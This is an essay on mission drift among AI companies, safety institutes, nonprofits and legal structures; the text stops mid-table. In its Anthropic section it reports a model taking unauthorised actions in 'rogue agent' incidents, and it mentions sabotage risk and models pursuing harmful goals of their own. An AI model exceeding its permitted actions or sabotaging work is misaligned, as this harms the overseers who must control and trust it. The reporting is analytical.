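Anthropic removed one threshold at a suspicious моment. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to publish a case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model was below this threshold but that it was getting hard to be confident. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy introduced a single, higher threshold and dropped the requirement to make that case.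 However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it had not simply avoided the subject.

It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, the officer responsible for the policy and the channel through which staff can report violations. It also added several things:

- A risk report every three to six months must say how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it is going ahead anyway. If the argument relies heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the board and the trust have to approve the report.
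- A public "roadmap" sets safety goals. They are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early.
- Anthropic will delay development in two situations. One is when it has a very capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

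Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started from strict safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if others were careless. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason is that stopping alone may make things worse, because the most careless developers would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also reported that parts of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear warning that could persuade governments to act. But its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, and longer studies take so long that better models are available before the studies finish. The US government had also shown little interest. Anthropic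 could have kept the old promise and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always pass, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger a very costly pause, the people testing it would be under pressure to find that it hadn't. Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, led the rewrite and explained the reasoning at length.

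### Two verdicts on the rewrite

Williams and Freund wrote for the research institute GovAI, though the views are their own. They disliked version 3.0 at first but came round to it. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse. They also point out that if the problem is that nobody can stop alone, Anthropic should be campaigning much harder for regulation. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a commitment the company would not have kept.

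Mowshowitz agrees that it was better for Anthropic to say so in advance, but thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on. The policy always said that Anthropic could revise it, so his case depends on what employees told people it meant. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic can't have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Habryka also says that Karnofsky had always described the policy as a looser commitment.

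Mowshowitz sees a pattern here. In Anthropic's early years, many people believed it had promised not to advance the frontier of what AI can do. It later did advance the frontier, and told them it had never promised not to. He and others had that impression partly from private conversations, which outsiders can't check. The evidence on the pause is much better, because Hubinger's comments are public and the sentence was in the policy.

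Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He therefore agrees with Williams and Freund about the decision, and differs from them mainly over how far Anthropic should be held accountable for having made the promise.

### Pausing without a promise

Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and the probability had fallen to about 0% by April 2026. Yet Anthropic slowed down twice later that year, after it had dropped the promise. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved a model taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI had also temporarily stopped some training.

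In a November essay, Amodei announced another delay. News reports differ on what Anthropic held back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in releasing new advanced models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the same essay, Amodei proposed laws that would limit how fast AI may improve itself, which partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint about regulation. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had criticized a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic because he thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than nothing.

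Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a real cost. Six weeks is not long, and the cost is hard to see from outside. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This means investors were not punishing the company for the delay, though the delay may still have cost it something.

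The new policy faced a harder test the same month, when Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which is roughly that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which based this on Anthropic's expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement of it. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had been shown the unredacted report. It calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just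 short of the 2 that the policy requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

Readers of the published policy could see where the line was, but not how close Anthropic was to it, and the wording gave them little idea of when the company would slow down. Similarly, OpenAI's 2023 announcement gives the share of computing power it promised to the Superalignment team, but only people inside the company know how much the team received.

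### Drift or revision

Both companies have kept their original aims, at least on paper. OpenAI has said in every tax return that it wants AI to benefit humanity, and Anthropic still wants the world to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely. But aims this broad settle very little, so the means matter more. OpenAI revised one of its means, open sharing, when it warned in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less. Freedom from financial pressure was also a means, but it was meant to protect the mission from investors who wanted a return, so OpenAI needed a very good argument for giving it up.

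OpenAI argued that it could not build advanced AI without far more money than donors would give, and it explained the shorter mission statement when it announced its restructuring. By then it had been taking investors' money for more than five years while telling the tax authorities that it was unconstrained. Investors and employees with shares gained. Some of the earliest supporters accepted the argument and stayed, but others left to found Anthropic, and many of the people OpenAI hired to work on long-term safety left in 2024. Judging by these records, OpenAI has probably drifted through goal displacement, in which a means, here money, replaces the original aim. The departures are better evidence of this than the removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement.

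Anthropic published its reasons with version 3.0, before it had faced the choice between stopping and falling behind. The change gave it the freedom to keep training, and it had already benefited from the old promise, since Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Most critics could follow the argument, and some accepted it. Version 3.0 was therefore a revision. The weak point is the two and a half years before it, when many people took the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic, as Williams and Freund say, did not correct them.

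## AI safety institutes, nonprofits and campaign groups

While OpenAI and Anthropic need investors, AI safety organisations outside the companies depend on ministers, donors and volunteers, who have their own reasons for wanting to change an organisation's aims.

### The British institute drops bias

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models and examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the unlikely but extreme case of people losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government created a new team at the institute to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias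 or freedom of speech. Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change".

Dropping two subjects changes the institute's work unless it was doing little on them. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, more or less implied that it was doing little when he said that its focus had been on security from the start. Critics were not reassured, and The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society.

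Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave Parliament fuller reasons in a letter. He wrote that other parts of his department already worked on bias, and that models were getting better at things that matter to national security. He kept loss of control within the institute's remit because risks might come from the models themselves and the government must not ignore them. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the institute's first grant fund under the new name, which offered up to £200,000 per project and covered research on keeping control of highly capable systems.

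The change was a fairly mild revision for people who backed the institute because of extreme risks, but those who backed it because of bias lost what they cared about and heard the reasons only on the day or afterwards. A more lasting worry is the partnership with Anthropic, announced in the same press release, to bring AI into public services and help the economy grow. Another government unit made that agreement, but Britain now tests Anthropic's models while hoping to profit from them.

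### The American institute stops reporting on American models

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the job of testing models under voluntary agreements with companies, and told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The statement does not list loss of control among these risks, and loss of control is hard to demonstrate fully before it happens. The centre must also look for covert, malicious behaviour, but the statement mentions this only for foreign adversaries' systems.

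The centre also took on the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, which has little to do with safety. This job can conflict with testing, because a finding that an American model is dangerous gives foreign governments a reason to regulate it. At the time, some safety advocates were relieved that the centre had survived. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

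The published work changed more than that suggests. Under its old name, the American institute worked with its British counterpart to test models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and published the results. Since the renaming, the evaluations of particular models in the news list of NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, have covered Chinese models. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of China's leading models. One of these, NIST (2025), scores how often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The American institute took up freedom of speech, mainly as a problem with Chinese models, in the same year that the British institute dropped the subject.

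The centre seems to have stopped reporting on American models in their own right, though it still publishes other work. In June 2026, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) overstates the change when it reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. NIST (2026) released an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July, and the centre has since published advice on handling incidents and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. American models still appear as comparisons, as in the joint British and American evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that NIST published.

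The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. According to ABC News, it hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. The administration has renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and has asked its officials to report informally to the White House. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official attributes the new reporting arrangement to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers think the arrangement could bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear that politicians will soften or suppress its findings.

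Almost none of this shows up in the centre's stated purpose. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 remit nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Anyone checking for drift by comparing mission statements, as people did with those in OpenAI's tax returns, would find none after 2025.

An elected government is entitled to change what a public body does, and Lutnick did so openly in 2025, though he relied more on slogans about censorship than on evidence. The silence about American models, however, is drift unless there turns out to be a good security reason for it. Congress was asking in August 2026 why the reports had stopped, which suggests that nobody had explained this beforehand.

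### MIRI, Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours

Changes at the nonprofits came from their own leaders and staff rather than from government ministers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put policy ahead of technical research in 2023, and has since tried to reach the public as well as policymakers. Its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky for general readers and toured to promote it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the two met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026 and that Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco the next month.

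This follows from the reasons MIRI gave for its turn to policy, so it looks like a continuation of the same revision. But MIRI has made it harder for itself to change position again. When it changed its mind in the early 2000s, it had few supporters to disappoint. Now that the public knows MIRI for claiming that anyone who builds superintelligence will kill everyone, announcing that the danger was smaller than it thought, or of a different kind, would be much more painful.

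Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, such as how much computing power goes into training models. In April 2025 one of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, left with two colleagues to start Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to automate all work. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI developers can train models to do jobs. Some people in AI safety were angry because donors who wanted the world to be better prepared for AI had paid for expertise that would now speed up AI development.

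Epoch did not drift, because its own aim did not change. It had never promised to slow AI down, and Mechanize's founders argued openly that automation would make people far richer. A donor could still reasonably feel let down. Epoch's handling of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, is a better reason to worry about capture. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems, and Epoch had not made this clear to all the mathematicians who wrote them. Besiroglu later admitted that Epoch should have been more open about it.

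The careers charity 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would put most of its effort into helping people work on the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. It kept its advice on other problems online but planned to promote it less. The charity had for years rated AI as one of the most pressing problems, and it published its reasons. This was a revision, because its aim of helping people do as much good as they can with their careers stayed the same.

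The charity's focus on AI will still change who turns up. A student who wants to work on malaria will find less there than before and may go elsewhere. The audience that remains will then make that focus seem right. This kind of selective departure makes changes in effective altruism hard to interpret.

### A few large donors

80,000 Hours, Epoch and MIRI have all taken money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In December 2024 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from the couple's foundation. He noted that it had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of MIRI and many Republican-leaning think tanks. The best-known alternative is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which depends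 largely on the fortune of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

When one donor provides half of a field's money, its preferences can shape the field without any group changing its aims, because the groups it likes hire people while the others shrink. Wealthy patrons had a similar influence on the civil rights movement. A large donor can also hold its grantees to their purpose, and the Townsend clubs showed that small donors don't guarantee good judgement. The danger of relying on one donor is that every group makes the same mistake at once, and few people who depend on the donor want to be the first to point it out.

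Public money would reduce this dependence, but America provides little of it. ABC News puts the American government's allocation for its testing centre at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British counterpart's budget. According to Transformer, the political funding network Leading the Future, which is backed by AI investors and executives, claims to have raised $140 million and has reported more than $75 million, over seven times the American centre's annual allocation.

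### What campaigners disagree about

The field's oldest quarrel is whether to concentrate on harms that AI already does or on the risk of extinction. People who work on present harms, such as faked sexual images or badly paid content moderation, often think extinction is an abstract worry for comfortable men in rich countries. Akshyae Singh, who runs a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, asked how people with no experience of a life like his in India could know what he needed. Those who worry about extinction fear that any law that passes will cover the smaller harms and leave out the larger one. Britain's decision to drop bias from its institute's work was a win for their side, whether or not they had asked for it.

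Campaigners also disagree about working inside the AI companies. Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with persuading labs to give more computing power to safety research, and with helping to shape President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the European Union's AI Act. But Trump revoked the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which wants a halt, says that climate campaigners learnt decades ago not to trust industry, while some people in AI safety still sort the companies into good and bad.

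Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, captured the outsiders' suspicion when he asked people to imagine that the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change. The insiders may still be sincere, but an outside observer has no easy way to tell someone who joined a company to restrain it from someone who joined for the money and prefers to give restraint as the reason.

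The third division is about tactics. PauseAI does not allow its members to break the law, which some activists think makes protests too easy to ignore. Michaël Trazzi, frustrated by a short PauseAI protest, spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025. Transformer wrote that activists were most likely to split over non-violent lawbreaking, such as blocking roads or getting arrested on purpose, which suffragettes and civil rights campaigners both used.

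On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. A group that lets anyone into its chat can't control what those people do, but it will have to answer for them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had earlier faced a milder version of this problem. It parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, within about three weeks, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would want the laboratories shut.

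In Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's experiments, radical tactics by some groups helped moderate groups in the same movement, but participants could easily tell the groups apart. Most people haven't heard of PauseAI or the Center for AI Safety, so they may well blame AI safety as a whole for anything done in its name.

### Whether to build a mass movement

These quarrels matter more as the field grows, and its members disagree about whether it should grow. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would do more harm than good, largely because he expects it to drift from its aims.

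Nobody knows for long which AI policies are useful, because that depends on changing details such as how good Chinese models are and whether developers spend their computing power on training a model or on running it. By the time Leicht wrote, a campaign to stop at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have been out of date, as would a campaign to restrict any model trained with more than about 10^25 calculations. Experts can drop a demand like that in a week. But people who join a movement commit to its demands and judge its success by them, so a new demand feels like a betrayal and can split the group.

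Other campaigns avoid this problem by pointing to results. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing supporters, because everybody can see whether fewer people are dying. AI safety campaigners have no such visible result to point to when the risk of extinction falls, so Leicht expects the movement to stick to outdated demands or slide into causes that are easier to rally around, such as jobs, inequality and dislike of technology companies.

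In 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and Leicht thinks it helped that the opposition was clearly genuine. If rich donors had been paying to build a movement at the time, he argues, supporters of the proposal could have dismissed the opposition as manufactured. He prefers small groups that each have one specific concern, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against child sexual abuse material.

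The Sierra Club's history partly supports him. The club reversed its position on nuclear power, but that took eight years, and AI safety campaigners may not have that long.

But his argument works much better against detailed demands than against a simple one. He says AI safety has no overarching goal as ambitious as Britain's departure from the European Union, which united people who wanted it for very different reasons. PauseAI and MIRI do have such a goal, an international halt. Chinese competition makes a halt harder to achieve but doesn't make the demand obsolete, and a movement could leave the technical limits to negotiators. The movement would have difficulty deciding what to do if a halt became impossible or unnecessary.

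Supporters of a movement argue that experts have little power on their own. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape them. Experts had relied on access to officials, and a change of president undid much of what they had won. Insularity was already among the most common complaints about the field in a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts two years earlier. McCoy and Sherman want to reach people through concerns they already have, such as their jobs, their children or a new data centre behind the school.

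The American testing centre is probably the best evidence for those who favour a large public movement. It was a body of experts with almost no public following, and the administration could change its purpose, lose two directors and stop its reports on American models with little political backlash. A large movement might not have saved the centre, but its members would have been ready to complain before August.

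An NBC News poll found that voters feel worse about AI, on balance, than about the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Yet extinction came last among people's worries about AI in a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic. Both sides accept this picture of public opinion, but McCoy concludes that concern about extinction can only get into law through a coalition, while Leicht concludes that the coalition will forget about it. Who is right depends a lot on the laws in question. A limit on new data centres might slow the most dangerous training even if its supporters had other aims, but a law on faked images would not.

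De Simone lets people join PauseAI for any reason, provided they accept its proposed solution. This rule is sensible because it gives members a task they agree on, which the American atheist movement lacked. De Simone also wants to keep the group friendly to both major US parties, having watched environmentalism become a Democratic cause.

None of this matters unless large numbers of people join, and so far they have not. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab lists five things a movement needs: grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. In June 2025 it thought that people were still more charmed by AI than afraid of it, and that AI had produced no disaster like Chernobyl and no leader like Greta Thunberg. Public opinion of AI has worsened since then, but the San Francisco protest in March 2026 still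 drew only between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. For now, the field is more exposed to the dangers of being narrow, such as capture by donors, employers or governments, than to those of being popular.

### How AI safety differs from earlier movements

A good AI safety researcher can quickly find a better-paid job, so the fear of losing a salary, which made Michels's party officials cautious, should be much weaker. Officers of the printers' union could also leave fairly easily, but they went back to work beside the members. The best-paid jobs in AI are often at the companies the researcher was supposed to keep in check, and people may soften their criticism of a future employer long before they apply. On balance, these job prospects should push the field towards capture and towards losing the staff who are least attached to the cause.

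The effect of the technology's speed is harder to predict. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK finds encouragement in the British campaign against slavery, but that campaign took 20 years to end the trade and about 30 more to end slavery itself. Rapid change gives an oligarchy less time to become entrenched and creates many honest reasons to change course. It also gives leaders a ready excuse, because "the situation has changed" is nearly always true in AI, and members have less time to check whether it justifies a particular change. Speed should therefore produce more justified changes and more drift, and make the two harder to tell apart.

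With so few visible successes, organisations have to judge themselves by other measures, such as papers, grants, new recruits or meetings with ministers, all of which can increase while the danger does too. The interviewers in Peter Blau's employment office had a figure closely related to their purpose, and pursuing it still distracted them from that purpose. The shortage of visible successes fairly clearly makes goal displacement more likely. It does spare AI safety the polio foundation's problem, since nobody is likely to announce that the job is finished.

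Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed report on how a model could help someone make a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. The environmental movement had little such secrecy. Martin Litton could photograph Diablo Canyon, but the public can't inspect an unreleased model. The gap in knowledge that gave Michels's officials their power is wider in AI safety and often has a legitimate excuse. Secrecy therefore makes oligarchy and capture both more likely and harder to detect, so its effect is probably stronger than that of the other three differences.

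## Legal safeguards: charters, trusts and foundation ownership

Founders who worry about what their successors will do can try to bind them by law. They might write the organization's purpose into a charter, or give a few trustees the power to choose the directors. Fewer of these arrangements than one would hope have been tested by a situation in which keeping to the purpose meant losing money.

### Danish companies with foundation owners

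The longest record comes from Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The founder gives a controlling stake to a foundation and can't take it back. The foundation has no owners or members, and its board follows a charter that usually requires it to look after the company and give spare income to a cause such as scientific research. The board needs the state's permission to change the charter.

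Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. Foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did, and the companies borrowed less and changed managers less often. Steen Thomsen's group has also estimated that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

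Part of that gap probably comes from which companies get a foundation. Founders rarely set one up for a failing business, and many businesses fail young, before anyone has thought about one.

An organization can also survive without keeping to its purpose. The Townsend clubs lasted for years after they had more or less stopped campaigning for pensions. A Danish foundation has an easier task than most guardians of a purpose, because keeping the company healthy is a large part of its purpose under its charter, and so it seldom has to choose between that purpose and profits.

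The foundations do use their power. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk with little more than a quarter of the shares. In late 2025, after the company had lost ground in the American market for weight-loss drugs, the foundation insisted on a new board, and the chair and six other directors stepped down. But the foundation was trying to make the company more competitive, so the episode is weak evidence of whether it would accept a loss for the sake of research.

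A charter can also change and still be useful. Carlsberg's foundation once had to own more than half of the company's shares, which made it hard for Carlsberg to raise money for takeovers. In 2007 the foundation got the outside approval it needed to own as little as a quarter, provided it kept a majority of the votes. This changed the means of controlling the company without changing the foundation's purpose.

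*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) found that, among 113 foundation-owned companies, those whose foundations kept some distance did better financially. A foundation can keep its distance by, for example, having few of its board members also sit on the company's board. A director who sits on both boards is partly judging their own work. The study measured profits, but the same problem arises when a foundation judges whether its company is keeping to a mission.

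### Commercial lenders to the poor

Microfinance organisations constantly have to choose between purpose and profit. They make small loans to people ordinary banks turn away, and a $100 loan takes nearly as much staff time as a $1,000 loan but earns a tenth of the interest. Many began as charities and later became companies to raise money from investors. Critics expected them to drop poor customers for richer ones. Researchers usually test this by looking at the average loan size, assuming that poorer people borrow less.

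In *Microfinance Meets the Market*, Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2009) compared 346 lenders. Relative to the incomes of poor people in each country, the typical loan from a microfinance bank was more than four times as large as one from a nonprofit. The two kinds of lender clearly serve different people, but that difference may have existed from the start. A comparison at one point in time can't show that any of the banks changed.

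*Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) followed lenders over 11 years and found that, across the industry, the average loan had not grown and lenders had not shifted towards city customers. Loans did tend to grow where lenders made more profit per customer or had higher costs. So the pressure that critics feared seems to exist, but it had not made the industry as a whole drift from its mission.

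*On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) explains why average loan size can be a misleading measure of mission drift. A lender with 1,000 poor customers who borrow $100 each might take on 100 shopkeepers who borrow $2,000 each, and use the profit to reach another 200 poor customers. Its average loan would rise from $100 to about $246, which looks like drift, but it would serve 20% more poor people. Good customers who return for bigger loans also raise the average.

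The measure can fail in the other direction too. Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a charity, sold about 30% of its shares to investors in 2007. Its loans were still small and nearly all its customers were women, but it charged them more than 80% interest a year. Muhammad Yunus, the founder of Grameen Bank, objected that this was not microcredit. Defenders replied that high profits would attract other lenders and bring rates down. Compartamos could have met a charter commitment to lend small sums to poor women while charging rates that many of its natural allies thought indefensible.

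### The ice-cream board

Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream maker that had always mixed business with left-wing campaigning, tried to protect its purpose by contract. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000, the agreement created an independent board that chose most of its own members and had authority over the social mission and brand integrity. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

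*The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (Page and Katz, 2012) disputes the common claim that the law forced the company's directors to sell to the highest bidder. The founders and their allies held shares with extra votes, and Vermont law let directors consider more than the price. On this account, the company already had good defences and its directors chose not to rely on them.

The first expensive disagreement came in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states withdrew investments from Unilever in response. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever to block the sale, and said Unilever had stopped paying the board's members. A judge declined to block the sale because the claimed harm was too speculative, and the two sides settled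 that December.

In 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had stopped Ben & Jerry's from speaking up for Palestinian refugees. It later also alleged that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive over the company's activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying that the promised independence was gone.

Unilever spun off its ice-cream business that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. After an audit criticised financial controls at Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation, Magnum said the chair of the brand's board, Anuradha Mittal, was no longer fit to serve. Mittal called this an attempt to discredit the board. Ben & Jerry's then adopted a nine-year limit on board service, which ended the terms of Mittal and two other members by early 2026.

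The term limit at Ben & Jerry's removed the people whose job was to restrain the owner, and they had not asked for it. A term limit is still a reasonable rule, and Croatian Wikipedia might have been better off with one. The Ben & Jerry's agreement had worked fairly well for about 20 years, while the company took positions that most multinationals would avoid. It broke down once those positions cost the parent company money.

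### What a public benefit corporation has to do

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of company that Delaware has allowed since 2013. Directors of an ordinary company are generally supposed to act for its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a public purpose in its charter.

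The law leaves nearly all of that balancing to the directors. An informed director with no conflict of interest meets the duty unless no sensible person could have approved the decision. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $20 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's market value is about $1.5 trillion, so $20 million is roughly one part in 75,000. Many investors could meet that threshold, but someone harmed by a model could not sue this way without owning shares. Since 2020, the law has also let a company drop the status if its board proposes it and an ordinary majority shareholder vote approves it.

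Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports experts' view that the structure gives Anthropic wide leeway over how to measure its own benefit to society. Directors of such a company have good legal cover whether they forgo a profit for safety or take the profit.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had much stronger rights than the board at Ben & Jerry's. It controlled the whole business, and investors had accepted terms that put the mission ahead of their returns. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

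Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Altman returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*), and most of the directors who had removed him left.

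An independent review found that the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not a worry about safety, so this was not simply a case of safety losing to money. The board also explained its decision badly. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said months later that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learnt of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If employees had heard this at the time, some might have sided with the board.

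Even so, the board's legal right to dismiss Altman was never really in doubt. The board lost because the company consisted largely of staff who could leave together and computers that Microsoft owned. A board that had built support among the staff beforehand, or had a replacement they trusted, might have kept its decision in place.

### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in it.

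The attorneys general attached conditions. According to Stokel-Walker, a memorandum with California confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. It also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's conditions also require the company's directors to consider the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make decisions about safety and security. That is much stricter than the balancing the law requires of other public benefit corporations.

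The weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit taxation, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote. But Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop a release.

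The attorneys general probably did more for OpenAI's stated purpose than its board did in 2023. They could block the restructuring, and they did not depend on OpenAI's staff or Microsoft's computers. But they are elected politicians with many other duties, and they had this much leverage because OpenAI needed their consent at the time.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued as a donor to enforce its mission, arguing that its leaders had betrayed a charity for private gain. OpenAI replied that he wanted to hold back a competitor to his own AI company. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the case ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

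Time limits like this work much better for a sudden breach than for gradual drift. Someone who sued in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, would have been told that the nonprofit was still in charge and that nothing had gone wrong yet. By the time the evidence was much stronger, it was too late to sue. OpenAI's out-of-date mission statements probably didn't help donors tell when to object.

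### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Anthropic calls its structure "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts five kinds of share.

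| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
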